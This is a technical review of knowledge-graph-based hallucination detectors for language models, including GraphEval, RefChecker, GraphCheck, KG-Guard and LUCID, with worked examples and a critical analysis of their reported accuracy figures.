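Suppose the source reads "France introduced euro coins in 2002, and Slovenia introduced them in 2007. France no longer accepts the franc." A model writes "France introduced euro coins in 2007. It no longer accepts the franc." The first sentence has the wrong date and the second is correct. The entities are France, the euro coins, 2007 and the franc, and "it" refers to France. A careful extraction gives two triples:

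- (France, introduced euro coins in, 2007)
- (France, no longer accepts, the franc)

The source contradicts the first triple and supports the second, so GraphEval flags the answer and shows the reader which claim is wrong. Less careful extractions of the same two sentences lead to mistakes:

| Fault | Extracted triples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Date dropped | (France, introduced, euro coins) | The source supports the triple, so the wrong date goes unnoticed |
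| Date split off | (France, introduced, euro coins), (euro coins, introduced in, 2007) | The source supports both, the second because of Slovenia, so the wrong date goes unnoticed |
| Negation dropped | (France, accepts, the franc) | The source contradicts the triple, so a correct sentence causes a false alarm |

GraphEval's prompt is meant to prevent such losses by telling the model to include all the information and not to split related facts. One of its examples puts a quantity in the relation: (Italy, had 3.6x times more cases of coronavirus than, China). But that triple is just the original sentence cut into three pieces, so checking it is hardly different from checking the sentence. The prompt also tells the model to discard any triple that doesn't make sense when read as a sentence, and GraphEval then doesn't check the discarded claim.

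### Gains on longer summaries

Sansford and colleagues tested GraphEval on machine-written summaries of news articles that people had already compared with the originals. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faulty and sound summaries and is 50% for guessing:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty summaries flagged + share of sound summaries passed)

They ran three entailment models, first on each whole summary and then on its triples:

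| Entailment model | SummEval (63 words on average) | QAGS-C (49 words) | QAGS-X (18 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 66.0 → 71.5 | 63.5 → 72.2 | 75.5 → 75.2 |
| TRUE | 61.3 → 72.4 | 61.8 → 71.7 | 72.6 → 73.9 |
| TrueTeacher | 74.9 → 79.2 | 75.6 → 78.1 | 79.0 → 79.6 |

The gain averaged 6.2 points but was almost zero on the 18-word summaries. Sansford and colleagues suggest that very short texts contain few facts to separate, and that extraction may lose some of their detail.

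The comparison doesn't show that triples caused the gain, because it includes no version that splits the summaries into sentences. The flagging rule may also have helped, since a summary with ten triples has ten chances to fail. This makes GraphEval stricter than the same entailment model applied once to the whole summary. If the plain model was too lenient at a threshold of 0.5, lowering the threshold might have produced part of the improvement.

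Knowing which triple failed also makes a targeted correction possible. Sansford and colleagues had a model correct each flagged triple and put the result back into the summary. After correction, 54 to 70% of the flagged summaries passed, depending on the dataset and the entailment model. However, the detector that had flagged the summaries also judged the corrections, and Sansford and colleagues say that people should assess them.

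### Triples compared with sentences

Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024), in *RefChecker*, did compare triples with sentences. They collected 2,100 responses from seven language models, and people labelled about 11,000 triples from those responses as supported by a reference text, contradicted by it or impossible to verify from it. Hu and colleagues then divided the same responses in four ways and ran seven checkers on each version. The response as a whole received the worst label given to any of its parts. The scores are F1, averaged over the three labels:

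| Checker | Whole response | Sentences | Short phrases | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-NLI | 44.9 | 52.0 | 50.2 | 55.2 |
| AlignScore | 46.1 | 53.2 | 50.7 | 57.6 |
| GPT-4 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 47.5 | 58.8 |
| Claude 2 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 34.6 | 41.0 |
| Average of all seven | 47.4 | 52.4 | 47.5 | 55.0 |

Triples scored 7.7 points higher than whole responses on average. Splitting responses into sentences accounted for 5.0 of those points, about two-thirds of the gain. The paper reports a 10-point lead for triples, which matches its figures only if Claude 2 is left out.

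Short phrases did worse than sentences, so smaller pieces are not always better. Hu and colleagues think this is partly because short phrases overlap and lack clear boundaries, whereas a triple has a fixed form. RefChecker checks each triple separately, so the links between triples do not affect these results.

The gain also depended on the checker. The five smaller checkers improved by 10 to 14 points with triples, GPT-4 improved by only 2.9, and Claude 2 lost 5.5. One likely reason for Claude 2's loss is that false alarms add up. If a checker wrongly rejects a sound claim with probability *e*, and its errors are independent, then for a sound response with *n* parts:

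chance of a false alarm = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a checker has a 5% error rate on each check, a response checked as two sentences has a 10% chance of a false alarm, while the same response split into ten triples has a 40% chance. Claude 2 was especially prone to such errors. It labelled as contradicted 1,830 of the 2,622 triples that people had labelled unverifiable. Hu and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards its own knowledge over the reference text.

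### Giving the verifier graphs as well as text

GraphEval and RefChecker both treat an answer's graph as a list. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GraphCheck*, tried to use the connections too. A language model extracts triples from both the claim and the source document. A graph neural network turns each of the two graphs into a vector, with each entity taking in information from its neighbours. A second language model, the verifier, then reads these vectors together with the full text:

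verdict = LLM(claim graph, document graph, claim and document text)

The verdict is "support" or "unsupport". Keeping the text lets the verifier still find a date that the extraction lost. Chen and colleagues trained the graph network on 14,000 synthetic labelled examples and left the verifier's weights unchanged.

Across seven benchmarks, the graphs raised the average balanced accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 65.3% to 71.1%, and that of Qwen2.5 72B from 63.6% to 70.7%. Llama's largest gain, 12.8 points, was on summaries of news articles averaging 324 words. On PubHealth, whose source texts average 77 words, its accuracy fell by 3.3 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model already handles short texts well and that the extra information can interfere.

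It is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the graphs, because the system that used them was trained on labelled examples of the task and plain Llama was not. Training the vectors could have changed how strict the verifier was, whatever the graphs contained. Accuracy generally rose with more training data, which fits either explanation. A better control would be to train similar vectors on the same examples without graphs.

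The 71.1% average is also slightly inflated. Chen and colleagues tried two kinds of graph network and reported the better score on each of the four general benchmarks as the main result. Using the same kind for all four would lower the average to about 70.4%, if the three medical scores stayed the same.

GraphCheck also highlights the triples that receive the most attention in its graph network, and Chen and colleagues present these as the basis for the verdict. The corrupted ConceptNet experiment gave reasons to doubt explanations of this kind. GraphEval, by contrast, rejects an answer if any of its triples is flagged, so a flagged triple is the actual reason for the verdict.

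### Comparing two extracted graphs

*Graphing the Truth* (Agrawal, 2025) extends GraphEval to GraphEval+, which extracts triples from the source text as well as the answer. It finds the source triples closest in meaning to each answer triple and gives the entailment model only those matches, so the model doesn't have to process a long document.

GraphEval+ scored 53.0% on SummEval, barely better than guessing. The GraphEval paper reports that the same entailment model scored 66.0% when it checked whole summaries and 71.5% when used with GraphEval. Agrawal suspects that the program counted every failed extraction as a hallucination. Extracting triples from the source also risks losing evidence. If those triples left out the year 2002, a correct statement of when France introduced euro coins would have no support.

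*HalluGraph* (2025) also builds graphs from the source text and the answer, and adds one from the question. It checks answers about legal documents, where a single wrong name or citation matters even when the rest of the answer is right.

Haskins and Adams (2025), in *KEA Explain*, compare the graphs as wholes:

1. A language model extracts one graph from the answer and one from the source. For questions without a source text, the second graph comes mainly from Wikidata.
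2. For each answer triple, a program keeps the source triple closest in meaning.
3. It groups similar labels, so that "Paris" and "capital of France" count as the same.
4. It calculates how similar the two graphs are, and flags the answer if the result is below a threshold.

The last step uses the Weisfeiler–Lehman kernel, a standard measure of graph similarity. In each round, the kernel gives every node a new label that combines its current label with those of its neighbours. If φ(G) is the list of how often each label has occurred in graph *G*, including the original labels, then

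similarity = φ(G) · φ(G′) / (‖φ(G)‖ ‖φ(G′)‖)

In the euro example, suppose the answer's graph joins France to 2007 and the franc, and the source's graph joins France to 2002 and the franc. For simplicity, we ignore the names of the relations. Two original labels match, "France" and "franc". After one round only the franc's label matches, because France has different neighbours in the two graphs. From the second round on, no labels match. Haskins and Adams used five rounds, which gives each graph 18 labels, so the similarity is 3/18, or 0.17.

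Whether that counts as a hallucination depends on the threshold. Haskins and Adams used 0.15 for SummEval and 0.5 for QAGS-C, so the wrong date would pass at the SummEval threshold but fail at the QAGS-C one. The grouping step could also hide the error if it treated 2002 and 2007 as similar labels because both are years.

KEA Explain's balanced accuracy was 76.1% on SummEval and 71.1% on QAGS-C, while GraphEval with its best entailment model reached 79.2% and 78.1%. KEA Explain's figures are optimistic because Haskins and Adams chose the thresholds that worked best on the test data. On SummEval, only 27.6% of the summaries that KEA Explain flagged were faulty.

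On a set of biographies written by GPT-3, its F1 was 0.841 and its balanced accuracy was 52.3%. But 73% of the examples contained errors, so flagging every example would give an F1 of 0.844.

The system's explanations are more distinctive because it builds them from pairs of triples that agree in two parts and differ in the third, such as (France, capital city, Paris) and (France, capital, Rome). A language model then describes the mismatch in prose. When one summary stated that the cricketer Ben Stokes had broken his neck, the language model wrote that he had broken his wrist by punching a locker.

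Across 20 faulty summaries, the explanations were rated 4.85 out of 5 on average for the least accurate summaries, but only 3.15 for those with the mildest errors, which readers are most likely to miss. The explanation may also not be the reason for the verdict, because the verdict depends on how similar the two graphs are, while the explanation comes from a separate search for contradictions, which might find a different problem or none.

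### Where the improvement comes from

Much of GraphEval's gain seems achievable without triples. Agrawal also tested a method that replaces pronouns with names and checks each sentence together with its neighbours. With the same entailment model, it scored 70.0% on SummEval, 1.5 points below GraphEval. It took about 30 minutes, while GraphEval+ took eight hours. GraphEval's score comes from the original paper, so the small difference may not be reliable, but the result agrees with RefChecker's finding that sentences provide most of the benefit.

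Extra model calls don't explain the gain either. Chen and colleagues tested ACUEval, an earlier method that breaks a text into small claims and checks each with a separate call. Using Llama 3.3 70B and about five calls per example, ACUEval averaged 60.6% over the seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for the same model reading everything in a single call. ACUEval may have done worse because each extra call adds another chance for a false alarm.

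Evidence that the graph's structure helps is weak. GraphCheck provides the strongest evidence, but its gain may be due to training. KEA Explain uses structure more directly and did worse than GraphEval did with a strong entailment model, but the two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether structure helps.

Strong language models reading plain text did at least as well as the graph methods. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 73.6%, OpenAI's o1 72.9% and DeepSeek-V3 71.7%, all without a graph, while GraphCheck's best average was 71.1%. These models date from 2024, and current ones are much more capable, so a graph would probably help less today. *KG-Guard* (2026) includes a more recent comparison with LLM judges, but its judges read lists of triples instead of ordinary text.

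The graph methods were cheaper, though. Checking the 3,702 claims in one benchmark cost less than a dollar with GraphCheck or GraphEval, compared with $7.20 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $27.70 for o1. Chen and colleagues count one model call per claim for GraphCheck, a count that apparently leaves out the calls that extract the triples.

### Errors in the extracted graph

The main objection to all these methods is that they check the triples and not the answer. If the extraction leaves out a false claim, no checker can find it.

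Hu and colleagues measured how often extraction misses claims by having GPT-4 Turbo judge the extracted triples and list any that were missing. GPT-4 captured 88.6% of the claims in a response, Claude 2 captured 86.6% and the small open model Mistral 7B captured only 68.2%. Training Mistral on a larger model's output raised its figure to 84.8%. When people checked 30 responses, they found that GPT-4 had captured 92.2% of the claims and Claude 2 had captured 94.5%. Newer models probably miss fewer.

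Better models can't fully solve the problem, because a triple has no separate place for a date or a condition. Hu and colleagues give the example (Trump, president of, US), which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. It became true again in 2025. Without a date, the triple can't be judged simply true or false. They also note that some hallucinations come from faulty reasoning across a longer passage. Checking single triples is poorly suited to catching these, and checking whole reasoning steps may work better.

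GraphCheck receives the full text as well as the graph, but Chen and colleagues conclude that an incomplete graph of a long document can still mislead it. In one of their examples, a small model extracted triples from a document about a cancelled exam and left out the day and the reason for the cancellation. GraphCheck then gave the wrong verdict, although both details were in the text. With graphs from three stronger models, it gave the right one. Chen and colleagues know of no reliable way to measure the quality of extracted graphs.

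*TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) proposes some measures for this purpose. Their framework is for systems that build a graph from documents and then answer questions from it, but the faults they describe also affect hallucination detectors. A language model may invent triples or produce different ones each time it reads the same text. If the prompt contains worked examples, the model tends to find relations like those in the examples and miss others.

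It may also split one entity in two. In their illustration, *Inception* and *Interstellar* have the same director, but the graph lists him as "Christopher Nolan" for one film and "Chris Nolan" for the other. Each triple is correct, yet no path connects the films. This would hardly affect GraphEval, which checks triples one at a time, but a method that compares whole graphs could mistake the split for a factual difference.

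TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues recommend keeping negations, adverbs and modal verbs such as "may" in the relation. Otherwise, "the drug may cause drowsiness" could become (drug, causes, drowsiness), which is a stronger claim. They also propose measuring how consistent the extraction is by running it several times. For two runs that produce the sets of triples E₁ and E₂,

consistency = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|

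With more than two runs, the measure is the average over all pairs. Suppose one run on the euro answer keeps the year in its first triple and another drops it, while both produce the same triple about the franc. The runs share one of three distinct triples, so the consistency is 0.33, which is a useful warning. But if every run drops the year, the consistency is 1 even though the year is missing.

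The other measures used by TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues have similar gaps. One uses the probabilities the model gave to the words of a triple, which they acknowledge are an imperfect guide to whether a fact is right. Another counts the share of passages that yield at least one confident triple, so a passage counts as covered even if the model extracts one fact and misses another. A third uses an entailment model to check each triple against its source passage, which can catch an invented triple but not a missing one.

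To catch a missing claim, a program would have to reverse that test and check whether the triples together entail the original sentence. In the euro example, (France, introduced, euro coins) doesn't entail that the coins arrived in 2007, so the reversed test would reveal the missing date.

TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues have not yet tested their extraction measures. Their one experiment tested retrieval, using 96 artificial questions and five ways of searching a graph. When the search found fewer than half of the entities named in a question, the retrieved facts contained the full answer in 44.3% of cases, but the model answered correctly in 77.1%. A model can therefore answer correctly after a failed search, just as GraphEval can report no errors after a failed extraction. The researchers recommend storing the source sentence with every triple. If a detector also stored the answer's sentence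 with each triple taken from it, a reader could see the date or the "not" that the triple had left out.

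## KG-Guard: detecting wrong answers from the evidence graph

GraphEval and its successors must extract triples from an answer before checking it. When a system picks its answers from a knowledge graph, each answer is already an entity in a graph of retrieved facts. *KG-Guard*, by Albert Sawczyn, Piotr Bielak and Tomasz Kajdanowicz, is a small graph network that uses this graph to predict whether the answer is wrong. It needs no access to the language model's inner workings, so it can check models available only through an API.

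### From subgraph to verdict

Suppose a system has retrieved the two Paris triples and answered "euro". KG-Guard checks the answer in four steps.

1. A text encoder turns the question and every entity and relation name into vectors.
2. A program marks Paris as an entity in the question and the euro as a proposed answer.
3. It adds an extra node for the question and links it to Paris.
4. The graph network updates every node's vector in two rounds of message passing. A classifier then reads the euro's final vector alongside the question's and estimates the probability that the answer is wrong.

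The network scores each answer separately. If a system names France and Switzerland as neighbours of Luxembourg, KG-Guard can accept France and flag Switzerland.

In message passing, each node updates its vector using those of its neighbours. A simplified example has four nodes in a row (question, Paris, France, euro), each holding two numbers. The first number starts at 1 only for the question node, and the second starts at 1 only for Paris, the entity named in the question. In each round, every node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own.

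| Node | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Paris | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |
| France | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Euro | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

After two rounds, the euro's second number is 1 because a signal from Paris has reached it through France. This shows that the euro is within two hops of an entity in the question. A rupee node further away would still have two zeros. The question's signal has reached France but would need a third round to reach the euro, so here the classifier's only information about what the question asks comes from the separate question vector.

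The real network has 256 numbers per node. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each neighbour, and the relation names affect the messages too.

### Results on three question sets

Sawczyn and colleagues tested KG-Guard on answers that Llama-4-Scout gave to questions from WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish set based on Wikidata. The model saw a retrieved subgraph and could either choose entities from it or decline to answer. An answer counts as hallucinated if it isn't among the benchmark's reference answers. The scores are F1 for flagging such answers:

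| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Text classifier (RoBERTa) | 63.7 | 87.7 | 76.7 |
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 61.2 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, fullest prompt | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Majority guess (flag every answer) | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

The text classifier takes the question, the answer and the same triples as a list as input, and trains on the same labels as KG-Guard. Self-consistency runs the answering model on each question ten more times and treats an answer as doubtful if it rarely comes up again. KG-Guard needs none of these extra runs.

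Flagging every answer as wrong gets a high F1 on CWQ and PUGG because about 72% of the answers there are wrong. KG-Guard's F1 is only 3.9 points higher on CWQ and 0.8 points higher on PUGG. The gap in accuracy is larger, with KG-Guard classifying about 83.5% of the answers correctly on CWQ and 78.8% on PUGG, compared with about 72% for flagging every answer.

### Reading the triples as a graph or as a list

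KG-Guard and the text classifier use the same facts and labels, so comparing them should show whether the graph's structure helps. The text classifier's score on WebQSP is probably far too low, however, so KG-Guard's lead of 18.3 points there probably overstates the benefit.

Sawczyn and colleagues trained it three times. Its accuracy averaged 72.8%, with a standard deviation of 20.5 points. Those figures fit two runs at about 84.6% and one at 49.1%, which is what flagging every answer would score. Yet the small spread in F1 means that all three runs scored within about six points of 63.7, which is too low for a run with 84.6% accuracy. Such a run makes errors on 15.4% of the answers. About 49.1% of the answers are wrong, so even if every error were a missed wrong answer, the run would correctly flag the other 33.7%:

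lowest possible F1 = 2 × 33.7 / (2 × 33.7 + 15.4) = 81.4%

The likeliest explanation is that the program averaged F1 over small batches of answers. A batch with no wrong answers in it can score zero however good the detector is. The text classifier's F1 on the other two sets is also lower than its accuracy allows, so accuracy is the safer comparison:

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
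| KG-Guard | 85.9% | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Text classifier | 72.8% (about 84.6% without the failed run) | 86.1% | 76.3% |

By this measure, the text classifier is better on CWQ and slightly worse on the other two sets. Its training is less reliable, but the results don't show that reading triples as a graph is generally better than reading them as a list. PUGG's subgraphs average 108 triples, about five times as many as those in the other two sets, and some may have been too long for the text classifier to read in full.

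A version of KG-Guard given only the question, and apparently not even the proposed answer, scored 70.8 on WebQSP, 83.0 on CWQ and 81.7 on PUGG. The WebQSP score is higher than always guessing the more common label would give, so some of the signal there comes from how hard the question is. Adding the graph raised the score by 11 points on WebQSP but only two on PUGG.

Two simpler graph networks that ignored relation names scored 79.2 and 75.2 on WebQSP, and Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that most of the signal comes from the pattern of links and the marks. The networks differ in other ways too, but a detector that works this well without relation names can't be checking whether the triples establish the answer. It couldn't distinguish (France, currency, euro) from (France, former currency, euro). Like the counting model that did well on ConceptNet questions, it may rely more on how entities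 connect than on what the facts mean.

Jwa and colleagues' derivability check is easier to inspect than KG-Guard, which gives a probability without a reason. The check passes an answer only when a specific chain of relations leads to it.

### Whether the model's own justification helps

Llama-4-Scout also wrote a short summary of its reasoning and listed the triples it had used. Sawczyn and colleagues tried adding the summary to KG-Guard and marking the cited triples in the graph, but neither consistently improved its detection of wrong answers. They suggest that the network can already recover this information from the subgraph. Alternatively, models may cite equally plausible triples for right and wrong answers, so the citations would do little to help distinguish them. The paper gives no scores for this test, so it isn't clear how close the result was.

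LLM judges did not benefit consistently either. Adding the summary and the cited triples to the graph changed GPT-5-mini's F1 as follows:

| Prompt | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 55.9 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Graph, summary and cited triples | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |

Sawczyn and colleagues repeated this with two other answering models and another way of retrieving facts. Overall, GPT-5-mini improved in ten of the 12 comparisons, by about five points on average, so the justification usually helped it somewhat. Llama-4-Scout, a weaker judge, improved in only five.

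For Llama-4-Scout, nine comparisons separate the effect of the summary from that of the cited triples. Adding the summary lowered F1 in eight of them, by six points on average. Adding the cited triples to the summary then raised F1 in six, but only by 1.5 points on average. On PUGG, the judge caught 54% of wrong answers without the summary and 45% with it, perhaps because a fluent account made wrong answers more convincing. The cited triples don't seem to have had this effect. These results come from single runs, and the cited triples gave the judges no new facts because the whole subgraph was already in the prompt.

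### Trained detectors and prompted judges

KG-Guard had an advantage over the judges because it was trained on labelled answers, about 8,700 for WebQSP and 33,200 for CWQ, while GPT-5-mini had only a prompt. On WebQSP, 85% of the answers GPT-5-mini flagged were wrong, about the same as for KG-Guard, but it caught only 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 81% for KG-Guard. A judge that had seen labelled examples might have flagged more answers.

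The ranking also depends on which system gives the answers. With G-Retriever, which trains a language model to answer from a subgraph, GPT-5-mini was the better detector on all three sets, even with only the graph in its prompt:

| Detector | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, graph only | 85.9 | 88.4 | 90.5 |
| KG-Guard | 77.4 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

GPT-5-mini is also a small model by current standards, so a leading model might do better as a judge.

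Sawczyn and colleagues trained a new KG-Guard for every combination of answering model, retrieval method and pipeline, and never tested a detector on any other system. When they trained the network on the benchmarks' correct answers instead of the system's own mistakes, F1 stayed at 81.4 on WebQSP but fell to 81.7 on CWQ and 71.3 on PUGG. On CWQ and PUGG, KG-Guard seems to have learned error patterns specific to one system, which may not carry over to another.

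A signal can even reverse between models. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, linked the sentences of an answer to retrieved passages with similar wording and scored how well connected they were. Sound answers from three Llama-2 models had higher average scores than hallucinated ones, but hallucinated answers scored higher for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. GPT-4's unsupported claims were often worded like the passages, so they looked well connected. The differences were small, and GPT-4's result is probably based on only about six hallucinated answers in the test set.

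### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

KG-Guard's labels record whether an answer matches the reference, not whether the graph supports it. If the link from France to the euro is missing but the euro appears elsewhere in the subgraph, "euro" still counts as correct. But an answer the graph establishes counts as hallucinated if the reference leaves it out. According to Zhang and colleagues, WebQSP's reference answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is "2005", so any place a system named would count as a hallucination.

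Failed searches complicate the labels further. The retrieved subgraph contained no reference answer for 37% of WebQSP test questions, 52% of PUGG's and 60% of CWQ's. Every answer to these questions is wrong, because the model can choose only from the subgraph. By a rough calculation from the reported rates, they produced about a third of the wrong answers on WebQSP and about 70% on each of the other two sets. Much of the detector's task on CWQ and PUGG is therefore to recognize that the search failed. This is useful, and closer to judging whether the evidence is sufficient, but it assesses the whole subgraph more than a particular answer.

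### Sending flagged answers back

Sawczyn and colleagues also used KG-Guard to correct answers. They told Llama-4-Scout which answers the detector had flagged and asked it to try again, up to five times. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

| Measure | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 59.5 → 72.5 | 57.2 → 71.7 | 53.1 → 67.2 |
| Exact match | 42.8 → 60.4 | 51.1 → 68.8 | 45.3 → 62.3 |

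These are large gains, but they may not all be due to the flags. The experiment has no control in which the model tries again without flags or with random ones, and a second attempt alone can fix some mistakes.

The scores can't be ordinary exact-match scores over all the test questions. On CWQ, only 39.9% of the subgraphs contained a reference answer, so a model that must choose from the subgraph could not answer as many as 68.8% of the questions correctly. Either the evaluation left out questions whose answer was missing, or it counted declining to answer as correct in those cases. If declining counted, some of the gain may come from the model withdrawing flagged answers without finding better ones.

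Evidence graphs can also help choose among several answers. Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, had a model propose many answers to each question, because the right one is often among the first 10 to 40 even when the top answer is wrong. For each candidate, a program collects the shortest paths between it and the question's entities. A ranking model then scores the candidates using features such as path length and a written description of the subgraph. The method improved the ranking of correct answers on questions about Wikidata. It also produces a connected subgraph for many wrong candidates, so a path from question to answer is weak evidence by itself.

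### Attention and alignment inside the model

Other detectors look inside the answering model, which requires access to its weights. Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, proposed two scores. The first, path reliance degree, measures how much the model's attention goes to the shortest path between the question's entities and the correct answer:

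path reliance degree = average of (attention to path tokens − attention to all other tokens)

The average covers every layer, every attention head (a unit that determines which earlier tokens to draw on) and every token of the answer. If 80% of the attention from "euro" goes to the two Paris triples and 20% to the rest of the prompt, the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The second, semantic alignment score, compares the model's internal vector for each answer token, *h*ₜ, with its vectors for the path triples and related neighbouring triples, *g*ᵢ. It takes the closest match for each token and averages over the *T* tokens:

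semantic alignment score = (1/T) × Σ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

Li and colleagues expected hallucinations to combine high path reliance with low alignment. They tested 5,000 answers from Llama-2-7B to one-hop questions about films, and counted an answer as hallucinated if its words overlapped too little with the reference. They then split the answers at the median of each score and compared hallucination rates:

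| | Low alignment | High alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Low path reliance | 22.2% | 5.0% |
| High path reliance | 10.9% | 9.5% |

Low alignment went with more errors in both rows. Path reliance had no consistent effect, since high reliance went with fewer errors when alignment was low but more when alignment was high. This is less surprising than Li and colleagues suggest. For a one-hop question, the shortest path is usually the triple that answers it, so attending to that triple should help.

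A detector using both scores had an AUC of 0.66 for Llama-2-7B and 0.67 for Qwen2.5-7B. AUC is the probability that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding surface features, such as the answer's length and number of commas, raised the AUC to 0.83 and 0.85. Li and colleagues did not report a detector that used only surface features, which might have done nearly as well. Length could help simply because extra words reduce an answer's overlap with the reference.

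The questions come from MetaQA. Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of 60 MetaQA items and judged only 20% correct. A more basic problem is that both scores require the correct answer, which the program needs to find the shortest path but a deployed system wouldn't have. Using the proposed answer instead would give a different score, which Li and colleagues did not test.

### LUCID: attention spread over the graph

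LUCID, which Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, introduced in June, doesn't need the correct answer when it runs. It feeds the model's attention into a graph network. For an entity *e*, in layer *l* and attention head *h*, the program averages the attention *α* from the answer's tokens, *A*, to the entity's tokens, *Tₑ*:

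attention to e = (1 / (|Tₑ| × |A|)) × Σ α, summed over all pairs of an answer token and an entity token

A model with 28 layers of 28 heads therefore gives 784 numbers for each entity. The program does the same for each relation and adds a score for how similar the relation's name is to the question. Two rounds of message passing combine these numbers across the subgraph, and a classifier estimates the probability that the response contains a hallucination.

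Zhu and colleagues used human labels instead of reference answers. Annotators marked a response as hallucinated if any statement in it conflicted with, or lacked support from, the facts or the retrieved triples. The hallucination rate averaged 29.65% across three systems, including Think-on-Graph, and three question sets. In one example, the model had to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. The triples identify MarketMakers as a business conference, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo because it "sounds like a business-focused event".

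This definition is broader than KG-Guard's, because a correct answer with a false statement in its explanation also counts as hallucinated. But it combines truth and support in one label, so the 29.65% doesn't show how often the model went beyond its evidence and how often it was wrong.

LUCID's AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.81. Its accuracy averaged 73%, compared with about 70% for a detector that never flags anything, given the average hallucination rate. Zhu and colleagues compared LUCID with 15 other methods in nine tests, scoring each method by the average of its accuracy, AUC and correlation with the labels. LUCID came first in every test, but it beat the next-best method by only 0.01 to 0.02.

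Zhu and colleagues' tests are stricter than KG-Guard's in one respect. They trained a single detector on CWQ answers from one system, Readi, and used it without retraining on three other question sets and two other systems. A version that ignored the links between entities did worse than every version with a graph network, which is some evidence that the structure helps. Replacing the attention scores with random numbers hurt performance more than removing the similarity scores.

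LUCID only observes attention, whereas *CausalGaze* (2026) intervenes on a graph of the model's internal states to trace which of them affect the output.

LUCID's predictions can still help decide which answers to check with a larger model. Zhu and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B answer every question and sent the answers with high predicted risk to Qwen3-235B. For Readi on WebQSP, exact match was 69.8% with the small model, 75.2% with the large one and 74.3% with the mixture. The mixture cost $25.97, while using the large model throughout cost $58.45. If costs per question were similar, about 44% of the questions went to the large model. Choosing that many at random would have given roughly 44% of the possible improvement, and LUCID's choices gave 84%.

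## Chain-of-thought rationales compared with evidence graphs

KG-Guard and the LLM judges improved little when given a model's own summary of its reasoning. Written reasoning is still the most common justification chatbots offer, and researchers have tested it in more ways than they have tested evidence graphs. Some tests check whether the steps are true and lead to the answer. Others change the prompt or the steps to see whether the answer depends on what the model wrote.

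### Matching written steps to triples

In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) checked written reasoning by converting it into a path. The models answered from memory in numbered steps, without seeing a graph, and a program then looked for each step in Freebase.

1. The program turns the step and every triple into vectors and finds the ten triples closest in meaning.
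2. It scores each of the ten, partly by whether the step names the triple's subject and object, and keeps the best one.
3. If the best score is below 0.7, the step counts as a factual error.
4. Each triple must begin at the entity where the previous one ended, and the last must reach the correct answer.

The score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = (similarity in meaning + match of subject's name + match of object's name) / 3

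One question asks for the currency of the country where the Brazilian cruzado "is also used". ChatGPT wrote that the cruzado was Brazil's currency from 1986 to 1989, then that Brazil is the country where the cruzado was used, and correctly answered "Brazilian real". But both steps match the same triple, (Brazilian cruzado, currency formerly used, Brazil), so the second step goes back to the cruzado instead of continuing from Brazil. The missing step is (Brazil, currency used, Brazilian real). ChatGPT had evidently learned this fact but didn't state it, so its reasoning is incomplete but contains nothing false.

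The scoring is lenient about relations. If a step contains both names exactly, it scores 0.7 even when its similarity in meaning is only 0.1. "France refuses to use the euro" would therefore probably pass as a match for (France, currency, euro).

Nguyen and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" if it passes every check. This covers provenance and some of sufficiency, but not whether the answer depended on the steps. They report that F1 for answers was higher than F1 for reasoning by an average of 15.76 points on CWQ and 16.44 points on GrailQA, another set of Freebase questions. Those gaps are not the share of correct answers with invalid reasoning, but the paper's recall figures give a minimum for that share. On CWQ:

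| Model | Correct answers | Valid reasoning | Correct answers without valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 24.6% | at least 31% |
| Qwen 7B | 28.4% | 16.9% | at least 40% |
| Qwen 14B | 36.4% | 24.7% | at least 32% |
| Vicuna 33B | 42.3% | 15.1% | at least 64% |
| LLaMA2 70B | 49.3% | 33.6% | at least 32% |
| ChatGPT | 48.2% | 35.9% | at least 26% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the gap between answers and reasoning grows with model size. But the gap as a share of correct answers was smallest for ChatGPT, the strongest model, and smaller for Qwen 14B than for Qwen 7B.

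The program rejected some sound reasoning. When two people reviewed 100 of ChatGPT's responses, they found that the program had recognized only 84% of those with valid reasoning. By a rough calculation, correcting for this would lower ChatGPT's minimum from 26% to about 15%. On GrailQA the minimum was between 82% and 95%, depending on the model, which probably reflects the test more than the models. To save space, Nguyen and colleagues kept only the parts of Freebase that the reference queries returned, so the program could count a true step as an error if it followed a different route.

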